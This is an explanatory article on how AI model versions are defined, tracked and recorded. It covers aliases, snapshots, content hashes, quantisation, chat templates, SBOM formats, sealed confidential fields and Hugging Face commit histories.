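# Model registries and version tracking for frontier and open-weight AI

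## What a model version is

A model registry is a database of AI models and their versions. Each entry, called a version record, lists one version's names, files, settings, origin, and test scores. Software engineers have kept similar records for ordinary programs for decades. Language models, the systems that write text in products such as ChatGPT and Claude, are harder to track. People use the word "model" for a name on a price list, a set of files, or the whole system a company runs to answer a question, and any of these can change without the others changing.

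Many users assume that the model they use stays the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions software developers who do not want their applications to break, researchers who want to repeat an experiment, and regulators who assess a model once and then assume that the company keeps serving it. All of them reach the model through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another, and cannot directly see what runs behind it.

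### The path of a request

The core of a language model is its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it turns input into output. In a finished product, several other parts handle the request before it reaches the weights and the output afterwards. The order given here is typical, but companies arrange the parts differently and seldom publish how.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, the name covered a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones, and smaller versions of both for people who had reached their usage limits. A router decided which model got each request. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, the router weighed the type and complexity of the conversation, and the company kept training it on signals such as when users switched models manually. Two people using "GPT-5" on the same afternoon could therefore get answers from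 different weights.

The provider then puts a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's words. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) reports that most commercial chat products use a hidden, undocumented system prompt, and that Claude is among the few whose company publishes any part of it. Small differences in a prompt can change a model's answers considerably. Providers may also add text to requests sent through an API. *Forty Questions* (2026), which identifies models from their one-word answers, found signs of this in the token counts that companies bill.

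Input filters screen requests for misuse. For Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, the filters are separate AI systems. When they flag a request about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training another model on Claude's answers), a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, replies and the user gets a notice, according to Anthropic's launch post, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) reports Anthropic's early figure that at least 95% of sessions ran entirely on Fable 5. In the rest, Opus 4.8 gave some of the answers. Filters also vary between sellers of the same model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) notes that Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter to GPT-5 models by default, and that OpenAI's own API does not have this filter.

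A chat template turns the conversation into one continuous text, with control markers to show where each speaker begins and ends. The model learns its markers in training. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* gives the example of Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, two chat models that descend from the same model but use different markers; either would perform drastically worse with the wrong ones. The tokenizer then cuts the text into short pieces called tokens and replaces each with a number. Images need a separate encoding step. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that on 25 September 2026 the company fixed an encoding bug that had degraded image understanding in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Both models kept their names, and OpenAI advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations.

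Only at this point do the weights come in. From the sequence of tokens they produce a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Sampling settings turn the scores into a choice. If token *i* has logit *z<sub>i</sub>*, then at temperature *T* its probability of being next is

P(i, T) = exp(z<sub>i</sub>/T) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(z<sub>j</sub>/T).

If the only two candidate tokens have logits of 2 and 1, the first has a 73% chance of being chosen at temperature 1 and an 88% chance at temperature 0.5. The software draws a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Customers used to be able to set the temperature and could therefore record it, but GPT-6 Astra accepts no custom value, and Google deprecated the setting for its Gemini models in July 2026. Output filters check the resulting text and may block or replace it before the user sees it.

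Inference software and hardware also add noise to a model's outputs. Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent the letter "x" to GPT-4.1 for two weeks in August 2025 and recorded the log probabilities of its output tokens (calculated at temperature 1). The values fluctuated around an average even though the requests were identical. Servers process requests in batches, so other users' requests can slightly change the arithmetic, and successive requests may run on different chips.

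### Who holds the files

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Michaelov and colleagues use a somewhat stricter definition, which requires the complete weights and tokenizer, a full description of the architecture, and enough code to compute the model's probabilities for any input. A person with these files has the middle of the path, from chat template to weights, and supplies the rest. Users of a hosted model can reach it only through a company's service and have no part of the path themselves.

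Many people pay a hosting company to run open-weight models for them. Abraham and Bucknall looked at OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, on two such hosts. Together AI states that it runs the weights in a 4-bit number format called MXFP4. Groq does not disclose its precision, so its customers cannot tell from the published files exactly which weight values produced an answer.

### Aliases, snapshots and hashes

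An alias is a model name that the provider can redirect to a different version. OpenAI's `chat-latest` points to the model ChatGPT currently uses, and the company redirected it in August, October and November 2026. Google changes the model behind `gemini-flash-latest` at each new release, with two weeks' notice by email. The name `deepseek-chat` has been in use since May 2024, and Abraham and Bucknall count ten documented releases behind it over nineteen months.

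A snapshot is a version whose identifier, according to its provider, will always refer to the same model. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025) treats the use of a bare alias as a programming fault and recommends writing `gpt-4o-2024-11-20` instead of `gpt-4o`. The date in that name suggests a snapshot, but dates are not a reliable guide in general. In Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias and `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a snapshot, because the company dropped dates from its identifiers between the two. Abraham and Bucknall treat `claude-sonnet-4-6` inconsistently, citing it as an alias in one passage and describing that generation's identifiers as immutable in another. The only entry in the list of snapshots and aliases on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page is the undated `gpt-6-astra`. An alias can also select different models in different sessions.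 Anthropic explains that `fable` in its coding tool selects Fable 5.1 in most sessions and Fable 5 in those that run through the company's apps gateway.

A snapshot's behaviour can change even if its weights stay fixed. Anthropic promises not to change the weights behind each identifier, but says it may change the router, safety classifiers and sampling logic, and warns that these updates occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` to decide on investments in one start-up pitch, varying only the founder's name, pronouns and university. Facchini made 5,400 calls in September 2025 and another 5,400 a year later, using byte-identical prompts. The model favoured founders from elite universities both times, but the advantage was about four fifths as large the second time. Facchini uses "version drift" for a change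 in how a provider serves an unchanged model, and "product drift" for the replacement of the model behind a name. The paper interprets the result as version drift but cannot confirm it, because nobody outside OpenAI can see the cause and the 2025 run did not log which model the service reported.

A content hash is a short string computed from a file's bytes, and it lets anyone who has the files check a version without relying on the provider's promise. SHA-256, a common hash function, reduces a file of any size to 64 characters, and in practice changing a single byte produces a different string. Among the sixteen services that Abraham and Bucknall studied, only Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, labels each deployment with a content hash and keeps older deployments callable. They conclude that an evaluator who records the hash can later verify that the service runs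 a bit-identical artefact (the fixed set of files that makes up a version). That seems slightly too strong, because a customer who cannot download the files has to trust that the hash Replicate reports is correct.

### Three things called a registry

Developers keep internal registries of what their training runs produce, and these can be very fine-grained. In *TensorHub* (2026), a system that moves weights between machines during training, every training step creates a new version numbered with an integer, and programs can request "latest" or the version *k* steps earlier. Each version has several full copies, each split across machines. Abraham and Bucknall leave such registries out of their study because outsiders cannot access them.

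Hugging Face is a more public kind of registry, where anyone can look up an open-weight model, read its description and download its files. Each recorded state of a model's repository is called a commit and has its own hash.

Governments also keep registers, which are official lists that a law or an authority requires. An entry may be a model, a system built on one, or a company, and the register need not hold any files. A reader who finds a developer's name on a register learns little about which weights that developer is serving today.

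### Five senses of "the same model"

Two models, or one model on two dates, can be the same in at least five ways:

- Same name: both requests carry the same identifier.
- Same bytes: the files are identical, so their content hashes match.
- Same numerical weights: every learned number has the same value in both, however the files store it.
- Same distribution of outputs: for every prompt *x* and every possible answer *y*, the two give *y* with equal probability, P(y | x) = Q(y | x). Chauvin and colleagues use this definition for comparing two services.
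- Same scores: both get the same result on some particular test.

If two copies of a model have identical bytes, they have the same numerical weights, provided that the comparison covers the weight files and the same software reads them. The same weights produce the same output distribution only if the rest of the process that turns a prompt into an answer stays fixed, including the template, the system prompt, the sampling settings and the filters. Most confusion about hosted models arises because a provider can truthfully say that the weights have not changed even though the answers have.

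Two models with the same distribution have the same expected score on any test that marks their answers by the same rules. Their observed scores can still differ by chance. If a model has an independent 80% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, its score has a standard error of 4 percentage points.

Hardly any of this works in reverse. Equal scores are weak evidence of equal distributions: a model that answers only the odd-numbered questions correctly ties with one that answers only the even-numbered ones. Nor does an equal distribution require equal weights. Take a small network that computes *W*₂σ(*W*₁*x*), where *W*₁ and *W*₂ are tables of weights and σ applies the same function to each intermediate value. Shuffle the intermediate values with a permutation *P*, and undo the shuffle in the next layer. The new weights are *PW*₁ and *W*₂*P*ᵀ, most of the entries have moved,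 and

*W*₂*P*ᵀσ(*PW*₁*x*) = *W*₂σ(*W*₁*x*),

so every output is what it was before, apart from rounding.

The name neither implies any of the other four nor is implied by them. For instance, Anthropic's September 2025 snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 has one identifier on the company's own API and a longer one on Amazon's cloud service.

### Five changes to one model

Suppose a provider offers a model called M and makes one of the five changes below, without changing the name or anything else in the serving stack. A record containing only the name would not show any of these changes.

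| Change to M | Same bytes? | Same numerical weights? | Same distribution? | Same scores? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights split into four files | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, apart from chance |
| Weights stored at lower precision | No | No | Almost never | Often close |
| Chat template edited | Weight files yes, whole artefact no | Yes | Usually not | Depends on the test |
| Name redirected to a successor | No | No | No | Depends on the test |
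| One extra training step | Almost always no | Almost always no | Not quite | Usually within chance |

Splitting the file causes a hash mismatch even though the model has not changed in any way a user could notice. Loading both copies and comparing them number by number can confirm this. Some changes of number format are equally harmless. Converting weights from the 16-bit format bfloat16 to a 32-bit format changes every file but leaves the weights' values the same, because the 32-bit format can represent every bfloat16 value exactly.

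Converting weights to a lower-precision format, called quantisation, loses information. If a format allowed only steps of 0.1, the weights 0.7371 and 0.7012 would both become 0.7, and nobody could recover the originals from the new file. Real formats use more sophisticated methods but lose information in the same way. Quantisation may leave the most likely next token unchanged in nearly every context and still shift the probabilities. A host can also quantise the weights while loading the model into memory, so the file on disk keeps its hash but the model runs with different weights.

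The edited template is the easiest of the five to overlook. AWS's *Handling Custom Chat Templates and Tokenizers* explains that the template can be stored in its own small file or in the tokenizer's configuration file. Somebody can therefore edit it without changing the weights, and a hash of the weight files alone will not reveal the edit. The edit may still have a large effect. Hugging Face's guide warns that if the template omits the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. A test that feeds M raw text, bypassing the template, would not detect the change.

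In October 2026, Google began redirecting requests for `gemini-3.7-flash`, a widely available model, to `gemini-3.8-flash`. The company announced this in its changelog, but, as Facchini points out, the model's response does not indicate it. The difference between the two models' scores depends on the test. In Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash*, the newer model scores 45.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and the older one scores 45.7%. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line, the newer model scores 90.8% and the older one 81.6%. An auditor who reran only the first test would probably conclude that the model had not changed. Hosts of open-weight models also redirect requests. *ContextEcho* (2026) records that Together AI's endpoint named DeepSeek-V3 served the later V3-0324 weights from March 2025.

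A training step moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the model's error on some examples. In the simplest form, the new weights are θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the old weights, L is the error and η is a small step size. Rounding erases some of these changes when the weights are stored. In bfloat16 the next number above 0.5 is about 0.504, so adding 0.00001 to a weight of 0.5 leaves it unchanged, though the same addition would change a weight much closer to zero. Normally enough weights change to alter the file's hash. The effect on answers is tiny but measurable. In experiments on open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, Chauvin and colleagues could detect a single step of additional training from the log probabilities of one output token. An ordinary benchmark would very likely miss it. TensorHub would give M a new number after that step, but a company selling M would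 see no reason to rename it.

People can reasonably disagree about whether two models are the same version, because they keep records for different purposes. Someone checking a download for tampering needs the bytes to be the same and can ignore the system prompt. A bank that has tested a hosted model for bias needs its output distribution to stay the same, or at least the part that affects loan applications, and identical weights would not guarantee that. A researcher reproducing a published result may need the same weights, template and sampling settings. Users have to decide what must stay the same for their purpose before they can judge whether a version record is good enough.

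## What a version record should contain

One way to decide what belongs in a version record is to remove a field and see which questions can no longer be answered. A record is enough to answer a question if any two versions with identical records must have the same answer. For example, if two versions differ only in their chat templates and the record has no field for the template, their records are identical, and a reader cannot explain why the two behave differently.

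The table applies this removal test to seventeen fields. Evaluation results also belong in the record, along with the settings that produced them.

| Group | Field | Question left open without it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name | Which model do papers, users and price lists mean? |
| | Immutable identifier | Which state of the repository, or which snapshot, should I request? |
| | File hashes | Is the copy on this disk the same version? |
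| | Dates | Could this version have written an answer from last March? |
| Contents | Architecture | Which software can run these files? |
| | Tokenizer | Which numbers did the model receive for this text? |
| | Chat template | How did the model know where the user's message ended? |
| | Precision | Are these the weight values that the developer tested? |
| | Licence | May a company sell access to the model? |
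| Origin | Base model and its version | Does a flaw found in another model affect this one? |
| | Training compute | Does a law with a compute threshold apply? |
| | Data description | Could the model have seen the test questions in training? |
| Deployment | Inference software and settings | Did a bug in one software release affect these answers? |
| | System prompt version | What instructions came before the user's? |
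| | Filters | Did the model refuse, or did a filter block it? |
| | Routing | Which model answered? |
| | Period of each setting | Which of these settings applied at the time? |

### Fields that need more than one value

A commit fixes every file in a repository, but file hashes are still useful once somebody copies the files elsewhere or the owner deletes the repository, because anyone can check a loose copy against its hash. Splitting a file changes its hash, so *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes joining the tensors (the tables of numbers that make up the weights) in a "canonical order" and hashing the result, which does not depend on how the weights are divided into files. The paper never defines that order, so two programs could compute different hashes from the same weights. A careful record would hold a file hash for checking downloads and a tensor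 hash, with its ordering rule, for recognising repackaged weights.

A quantised model's label may not fully record its precision. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) tried to rebuild quantised models in GGUF, a file format popular for running models on personal computers. They used what the publisher had disclosed: the full-precision weights, a calibration file, the release of the quantisation program llama.cpp, and a label such as "Q4_K_M", which means roughly four bits per weight. For Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model from Alibaba, this reproduced 260 of the file's 335 tensors on a computer with an x86 processor. The publisher had stored the other 75 in different formats from those the label normally implies. When Liu and Tsai supplied the format of every tensor, all 335 matched.

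On an Arm processor, only 193 matched even then. The rest matched when Liu and Tsai changed a compiler setting that controls whether the processor rounds between a multiplication and the addition after it. They scanned the model cards of 198 popular GGUF repositories and found that 19 named the llama.cpp release, but none stated that setting, the compiler or the type of processor used for quantisation.

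A record meant to support a rebuild needs a hash of the calibration file itself, because naming the calibration text is not enough either. When Liu and Tsai recomputed the file from the same text and quantised with their version, 141 of the 335 tensors changed. Somebody who only wants to check a download just needs to compare the downloaded file's hash.

### What existing formats hold

Hugging Face, which hosts over two million models, lets uploaders add metadata to a model's card, including its tasks, languages, licence, base model and evaluation results. The commit and the files are in the model's repository. The base-model entry links to another repository but doesn't specify a commit. Because the card describes the model itself, it has no standard place to record what a hosting company does with the model.

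CycloneDX, developed by the software-security non-profit OWASP, is a format for software bills of materials, which are inventories of a program's components. Its machine-learning version is called an ML-BOM. In the examples in OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, the model's identifier contains a full commit, each file has its own entry, and each quantised file in a repository can have a separate identifier. A pedigree field lists the models from which this one descends. But in the guide's example, the entry for the ancestor, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, has no commit, so a reader cannot tell which state of Meta's repository the derivative came from. CycloneDX marks tokenizers through an optional add-on property. The guide has no section on system prompts or routing. A host could record them in custom properties, but other people's tools might not understand them.

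The guide covers version 1.7, which became a formal standard in December 2025 as Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025). According to the guide, the model-card fields follow an early TensorFlow toolkit and need significant improvement. OWASP CycloneDX announced version 2.0 for autumn 2026 and expected Ecma to approve it in December.

SPDX, a Linux Foundation format, has an AI profile. SPDX's *AI*, which defines the profile in version 3.0.1, requires every AI package to have exactly one "concluded" licence, meaning the licence that the record's author decided applies. The descriptive properties in ND-CRANE's *SPDX 3.0 AI Package*, such as the type of model and information about training, are optional and mostly free text, so two records can both follow the rules and still be very hard for a program to compare. SPDX (2026) published a first release candidate of version 3.1 in January,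 for testing only. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) lists new profiles for services and operations, where deployment fields would fit naturally. SPDX had not announced a final version by early September.

Sharif's proposal is an individual Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), and it expired on 2 October 2026. It would link signed statements about the training data, the weights, any quantisation, the deployment and each answer. The deployment statement covers the weight hash and the hardware but has no field for the system prompt, filters or routing. A host could therefore change its system prompt, and answers from before and after the change would all carry valid signatures and the same weight hash.

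In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published 50 voluntary elements for AI systems. They include hashes, licences, lineage and tokenizer type, and mention input and output filters as an example of a security control. They do not mention chat templates, system prompts or training compute.

### A record for Qwen3.5-0.8B

The record below describes the Q4_K_M file from Liu and Tsai's experiment, which a publisher called bartowski made from Alibaba's model. Most of the technical entries come from their paper. Where the paper gives no value, the entry gives a place to look. In *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners ask authors to mark unknown information explicitly, and the record does so.

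| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | Qwen3.5-0.8B, Q4_K_M, published by bartowski |
| Immutable identifier | Copy the commit from the repository at download |
| File hashes | Compute SHA-256 after download |
| Dates | On Hugging Face by August 2026; copy the commit date |
| Architecture | Hybrid, with state-space layers; 335 tensors |
| Tokenizer and chat template | Inside the GGUF file, so the file hash covers both |
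| Precision | Nominally Q4_K_M; state-space tensors in 32-bit, some others in Q5_K, Q6_K or Q8_0; full list in the file's header |
| Quantisation | llama.cpp release b9222; calibration file in the same repository (record its hash); publisher's compiler settings unknown |
| Licence | Copy from the model card, and check the base model's |
| Base model | Alibaba's Qwen3.5-0.8B; commit unknown |
| Training compute | Unknown |
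| Data description | Link to Alibaba's documentation, or mark as unknown |

Readers can sometimes answer a question even when the record lists the relevant entry as unknown. Training compute is commonly estimated as 6*ND* operations, where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens. With 0.8 billion weights, each trillion tokens adds about 4.8 × 10²¹ operations. Alibaba would have needed roughly 2,000 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, so the model is almost certainly below it.

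### What a host has to add

Alibaba cannot fill in the deployment fields. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers can no longer observe a model's use once they release its weights. Whoever runs the model has to fill in these fields instead. Here is what an imaginary company might record if it had started serving this file in October 2026. All the values are invented.

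| Setting | Entry | From | Until | Public part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model file | The file above, by its hash | 1 Oct, 09:00 | – | All |
| Inference software | llama.cpp b10448, temperature 0.7 | 1 Oct, 09:00 | 20 Oct, 08:00 | All |
| | llama.cpp b10603, temperature 0.7 | 20 Oct, 08:00 | – | All |
| System prompt | Version 3 | 1 Oct, 09:00 | 12 Oct, 14:00 | Dates, sealed text |
| | Version 4 | 12 Oct, 14:00 | – | Dates, sealed text |
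| Input filter | Classifier 1.2, blocks scores above 0.80 | 1 Oct, 09:00 | – | Name and dates, sealed threshold |
| Routing | Prompts over 8,000 tokens go to a larger model | 5 Oct, 10:00 | – | All |

If a customer complains about an answer from 13:50 on 12 October, the company can see from the record that system prompt 3 was in use. To find out which model answered, it needs a log of individual requests, because the choice of model depended on the prompt's length. If the company's servers restart one at a time, the record also needs to allow overlapping periods, since both system prompts would be in use for a while.

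The G7 elements alone would not preserve this history, because their system timestamp gives only the most recent update. A host that overwrites its record loses the earlier settings. To avoid this, it could keep every numbered edition of the record and reconstruct the periods from those.

### Short or complete

People who want short records have a reasonable case. Spoczynski and Melara say in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) that hashing a 100-gigabyte model on an ordinary processor can take several minutes, and that every fine-tuned or quantised variant needs a new measurement. With dozens of variants a day, hashing takes hours of computing. Spoczynski and Melara work at Intel and are proposing a faster method, so they have some reason to stress how long hashing takes. For a company that releases a few models a year, a few minutes of hashing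 is negligible.

The need for secrecy is a more serious objection. A system prompt may contain work that competitors would like to copy, and knowing a filter's exact threshold helps people get past it. A description of the training data may expose a company to lawsuits or reveal its suppliers.

Long records can also contain errors. CycloneDX's guide gives two identifiers for an image model called tiny-yolov2 and describes the second as based on the first, but the first contains a commit beginning 4c46cd0 and the second one beginning 244fd47. A busy engineer filling in fifty fields by hand can make the same kind of mistake. A wrong entry is usually worse than a blank, because it gives the reader no reason to look further. In announcing version 2.0, OWASP CycloneDX recommends starting with a single use and adding more as needed.

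If a registry starts with a small record, some information will be lost. For instance, nobody can now recover the model name missing from Facchini's 2025 logs, but anyone who has kept a GGUF file can read its tokenizer and template years later. This suggests giving priority to fields that nobody can recover afterwards. A host that stores each model file under its hash can wait to fill in most of the contents group until someone asks, but it should log system prompts, filters, routing and software releases as they change. The program that makes the change should write the entry, so that the record does not depend on anyone's memory. Each blank field should be marked unknown, withheld or irrelevant, since only a withheld value is worth asking the company for.

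### Separating public and confidential fields

A company can publish a sealed version of a confidential field and open it later for an auditor, or for a national registry of the kind that McKernon and colleagues proposed in 2024. Let *m* be the text of the field and *r* a long random number. The company publishes

*c* = SHA-256(*r* ‖ *m*),

where ‖ means joining the two together, and keeps *r* and *m* private. To open the field it gives both to the auditor, who recomputes the hash and compares it with *c*. In practice the company cannot find a different text that gives the same *c*. The random number prevents guessing: if the field were a filter threshold from 0.00 to 1.00 in steps of 0.01, an outsider could otherwise hash all 101 possibilities and see which one matched.

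With many confidential fields, the company can publish one hash for all of them and still open them separately. Sharif's draft uses this method, called a Merkle tree, to show that a document was in a training set without revealing the rest, and it would work equally well for the fields of a record. Take four sealed fields, *c*₁ to *c*₄, and let *H* be SHA-256. The company computes

*h*₁₂ = *H*(*c*₁ ‖ *c*₂), *h*₃₄ = *H*(*c*₃ ‖ *c*₄), root = *H*(*h*₁₂ ‖ *h*₃₄),

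and publishes only the root. To open the third field, it hands over *r*₃, *m*₃, *c*₄ and *h*₁₂. The auditor computes *c*₃, then *h*₃₄, then the root, and learns nothing about what the other three fields contain. For a thousand fields, the auditor would need about ten such extra hashes. Sharif's version leaves out the random numbers, so anyone who receives a proof could check whether a neighbouring hash belongs to a document they already have.

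Sealing stops a company from changing its account later, but the company could still have sealed a system prompt it never used. The dates can be useful even while the text stays secret. A customer who sees that the system prompt changed at 14:00 on 12 October knows when to rerun their tests.

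## How open-weight repositories record changes

Hugging Face and similar platforms keep model files in git, the program most software developers use to track changes to code, so owners of open-weight models get part of a version record automatically. Git stores every change with its author, date and a short message. This history shows exactly which files somebody published, but it is much less reliable for identifying what those files are.

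The non-profit research group EleutherAI built Pythia, a family of language models, so that researchers could study how models change during training. According to the model card for *Pythia-14M*, the family has ten sizes, from 14 million to 12 billion weights, and each size comes with 154 checkpoints, copies of the weights saved at different points in training.

### Commits, branches and tags

Git computes a hash for every file from its contents. A commit combines these hashes with a reference to the commit before it. In outline, if H is git's hash function, the *n*th commit has the hash

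*c*<sub>n</sub> = H(*t*<sub>n</sub> ‖ *c*<sub>n−1</sub> ‖ author ‖ date ‖ message), where *t*<sub>n</sub> = H(names and hashes of all files).

A commit's hash depends on every byte in the repository and on the whole history up to that point. If somebody corrected a comma in the first README, every later commit would get a new hash. An owner therefore cannot edit an old version and keep its identifier.

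Hugging Face's commit hashes are 40-character SHA-1 hashes. In 2017, researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. An attacker who prepared two versions in advance might exploit this weakness, although git now detects the known attack. Anyone worried about this can record the SHA-256 hashes of the weight files alongside the commit hash.

A branch is a name that points to a commit and moves forward whenever the owner adds another. The default branch is `main`. EleutherAI gives each Pythia checkpoint its own branch, such as `step3000`. A tag also names a commit, but people expect it to stay on that commit. *How do Machine Learning Models Change?* (Castaño, Cabañas and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a developer who tags a release v1.0 so that users can always refer to that version. Git does not guarantee this, because the owner can delete the tag and create it again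 on a different commit.

### Weights outside git

Git handles multi-gigabyte files poorly, so platforms store the weights separately and put a small text file called a pointer in the repository. The pointer contains the weight file's SHA-256 hash and size. The commit hash depends on the pointer's contents, so each commit identifies the exact weights.

Hugging Face originally used Git LFS to store large files separately and has since moved to its own system, Xet. LFS treats a file as a single unit, so an owner who changes one byte has to upload the whole file again. Xet splits files into chunks of about 64 kilobytes and uploads only the chunks that are not already stored. It sets the chunk boundaries based on the file's content, so inserting a byte at the start changes only the chunks near the insertion. If the boundaries were at fixed positions, the extra byte would shift everything after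 it and change every chunk. Xet saves a lot of uploading when someone edits a file's header or adds a few tensors, but little after further training, which changes numbers throughout the file.

The move to Xet did not change old commits, because the pointers still contain SHA-256 hashes. In late 2025, the page for EleutherAI's *pythia-2.8b* marked its 5.68-gigabyte weight file as stored in Xet, although the repository's newest commit, 2a259cd, was more than two years old.

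### From "main" to files on disk

Suppose that in late 2025 a program asked Hugging Face's Python library for `EleutherAI/pythia-2.8b` without naming a revision. The download went roughly like this:

1. The library filled in the default revision, `main`.
2. The server looked up where `main` pointed and returned the full hash of that commit, which began 2a259cd.
3. For each file in the commit, the server returned a hash and a size. For the weights, it took both from the pointer.
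4. The library downloaded each file, unless its cache already held one with the same hash.
5. It stored the files under their hashes, made a folder named after the commit with links to them, and noted that `main` had meant this commit.

If EleutherAI had added a commit the next day, the same program on a second computer would have fetched different files. The first computer, if offline, would have kept using the old ones, because the library falls back on its note from step 5. Neither user would have seen an error. Passing the full commit hash as the revision, which developers call pinning, returns either that commit's files or an error message.

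A shortened hash is not a safe substitute for the full one. Seven characters allow about 268 million combinations (16<sup>7</sup>), so someone with an ordinary computer can vary a commit's message until its hash begins with any seven characters they choose. A repository owner could also give a branch a name that looks like a shortened hash, such as `2a259cd`. Hugging Face asks users of its library to give all 40 characters.

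Even a full commit hash covers only one repository. Many people publish a fine-tuned model as an adapter, a small file of changes to apply to another model's weights. The adapter's configuration names the base model but usually gives no commit, so a program that pins the adapter may still load the base from `main` unless it pins the base separately. Some models also load Python code from a second repository, which needs its own pin.

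### Nine commits of one repository

*EleutherAI / pythia-2.8b*, a page about the security company Protect AI's scans of the repository, lists the nine commits that made up the `main` branch before 2026.

| | Commit message | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | initial commit | Repository settings |
| 2 | create updated readme | Documentation |
| 3 | Upload tokenizer.json | Tokenizer |
| 4 | Upload pytorch_model.bin | Weights |
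| 5 | Upload config.json | Configuration |
| 6 | Upload special_tokens_map.json | Tokenizer |
| 7 | Upload tokenizer_config.json | Tokenizer |
| 8 | fix batch sizes and add paper | Documentation |
| 9 | Adding `safetensors` variant of this model (#2) | Weights, in a second format |

Counting every commit as a new version would give nine versions of Pythia-2.8B, but EleutherAI trained only one model for this repository and used most of the commits to upload its parts. The first four commits are not usable models, because the weights are added in the fourth and the configuration file, which describes the architecture to the software, is added in the fifth. The sixth commit, listed as 0c802a1 on EleutherAI's page, still lacks one of the tokenizer's settings files.

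The eighth commit, d37e168, changed the README, though a hurried reader could take its message, "Fix batch sizes", to mean a change to training. On EleutherAI's page for the commit, the message is attached to the README, which had grown from 13.4 to 13.6 kilobytes. Users pinned to the seventh commit run the same model as those pinned to the eighth.

In the ninth commit, a conversion bot added a copy of the weights in safetensors, a format that, unlike the older one, cannot hide code that runs when someone loads the file. Because the formats differ, comparing file hashes cannot confirm that the bot copied the weights correctly. Both files stayed in the repository, and which one loads depends on the user's software, so a careful version record includes the file name as well as the commit.

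None of the nine messages hints at a problem with the weights. Researchers found one in 2026.

### Changes to each part

| Part | Typical files | Possible effect | What a reader of the history sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | `model.safetensors` | Anything from no change to a different model | A new hash, often with the same file size |
| Tokenizer | `tokenizer.json` | The model receives different numbers for the same text | The edited lines, or only a new hash if the file is large |
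| Chat template | `chat_template.jinja` or `tokenizer_config.json` | Different text around every message | The edited lines, or one very long line |
| Configuration | `config.json`, `generation_config.json` | Different architecture settings, sampling defaults or stopping rule | The edited lines |
| Documentation | `README.md` | None on the answers | The edited lines |

Real commit histories mix different kinds of changes. Castaño and colleagues show part of the history of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, with successive edits to the README, tokenizer and configuration. Users who care only about the model's answers can usually skip the README commits, but companies should not, because the README contains the licence entry.

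Chat templates, which are short programs written in the Jinja language, need the most care. Older repositories store the template in `tokenizer_config.json` as a single line of text, so a one-word edit appears in the history as a replacement of the whole line, which may be thousands of characters long. Newer repositories store the template in its own file, which makes edits easy to read. Some repositories have both, in which case recent releases of Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models, use the separate file, while old releases read only `tokenizer_config.json`. Two people can therefore load the same commit and send the model different text.

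Some templates also insert the current date, so the model's input changes daily without a commit. Users can catch all of these differences by running the same conversation through the template before and after an update, with the date held constant, and comparing the resulting text. This takes a fraction of a second and does not require loading the weights.

### How well owners label their changes

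Three studies have looked at how people use these tools across many repositories. The first two are from 2024, and Hugging Face has grown a great deal since.

Castaño and colleagues collected over 200,000 commits and 1,200 releases from more than 50,000 models on Hugging Face. They sorted the commits by types of change specific to machine learning, such as changes to model structure or parameter tuning, and used Bayesian networks (models of how the probability of one event depends on others) to see which types tend to follow which. Releases tended to bundle significant updates, particularly to documentation. There were about four commits per model but only one release for every forty models, so most owners had given users no stable name for a version, and a commit hash was the only precise way to identify one.

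Owners more often put a version number in the repository's name. In *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face*, Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2024) analysed 52,227 language models and found 148 different naming practices. They also found that 40.87% of changes to weight files appeared in neither the version name nor the documentation. This is the most worrying result of the three studies for users, because they cannot tell what changed by reading the weights.

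Ajibode and colleagues also tested whether the version numbers follow semantic versioning, the software convention in which 2.0 signals a bigger change than 1.1. Major versions had 31 changes on average and minor versions had 10. But when they grouped the changes into nine categories, they found no significant difference between major and minor versions, and they conclude that owners often choose the numbers arbitrarily. That may be a little harsh, since a version number that reflects the amount of change has some use even if it does not help a user guess the kind of change.

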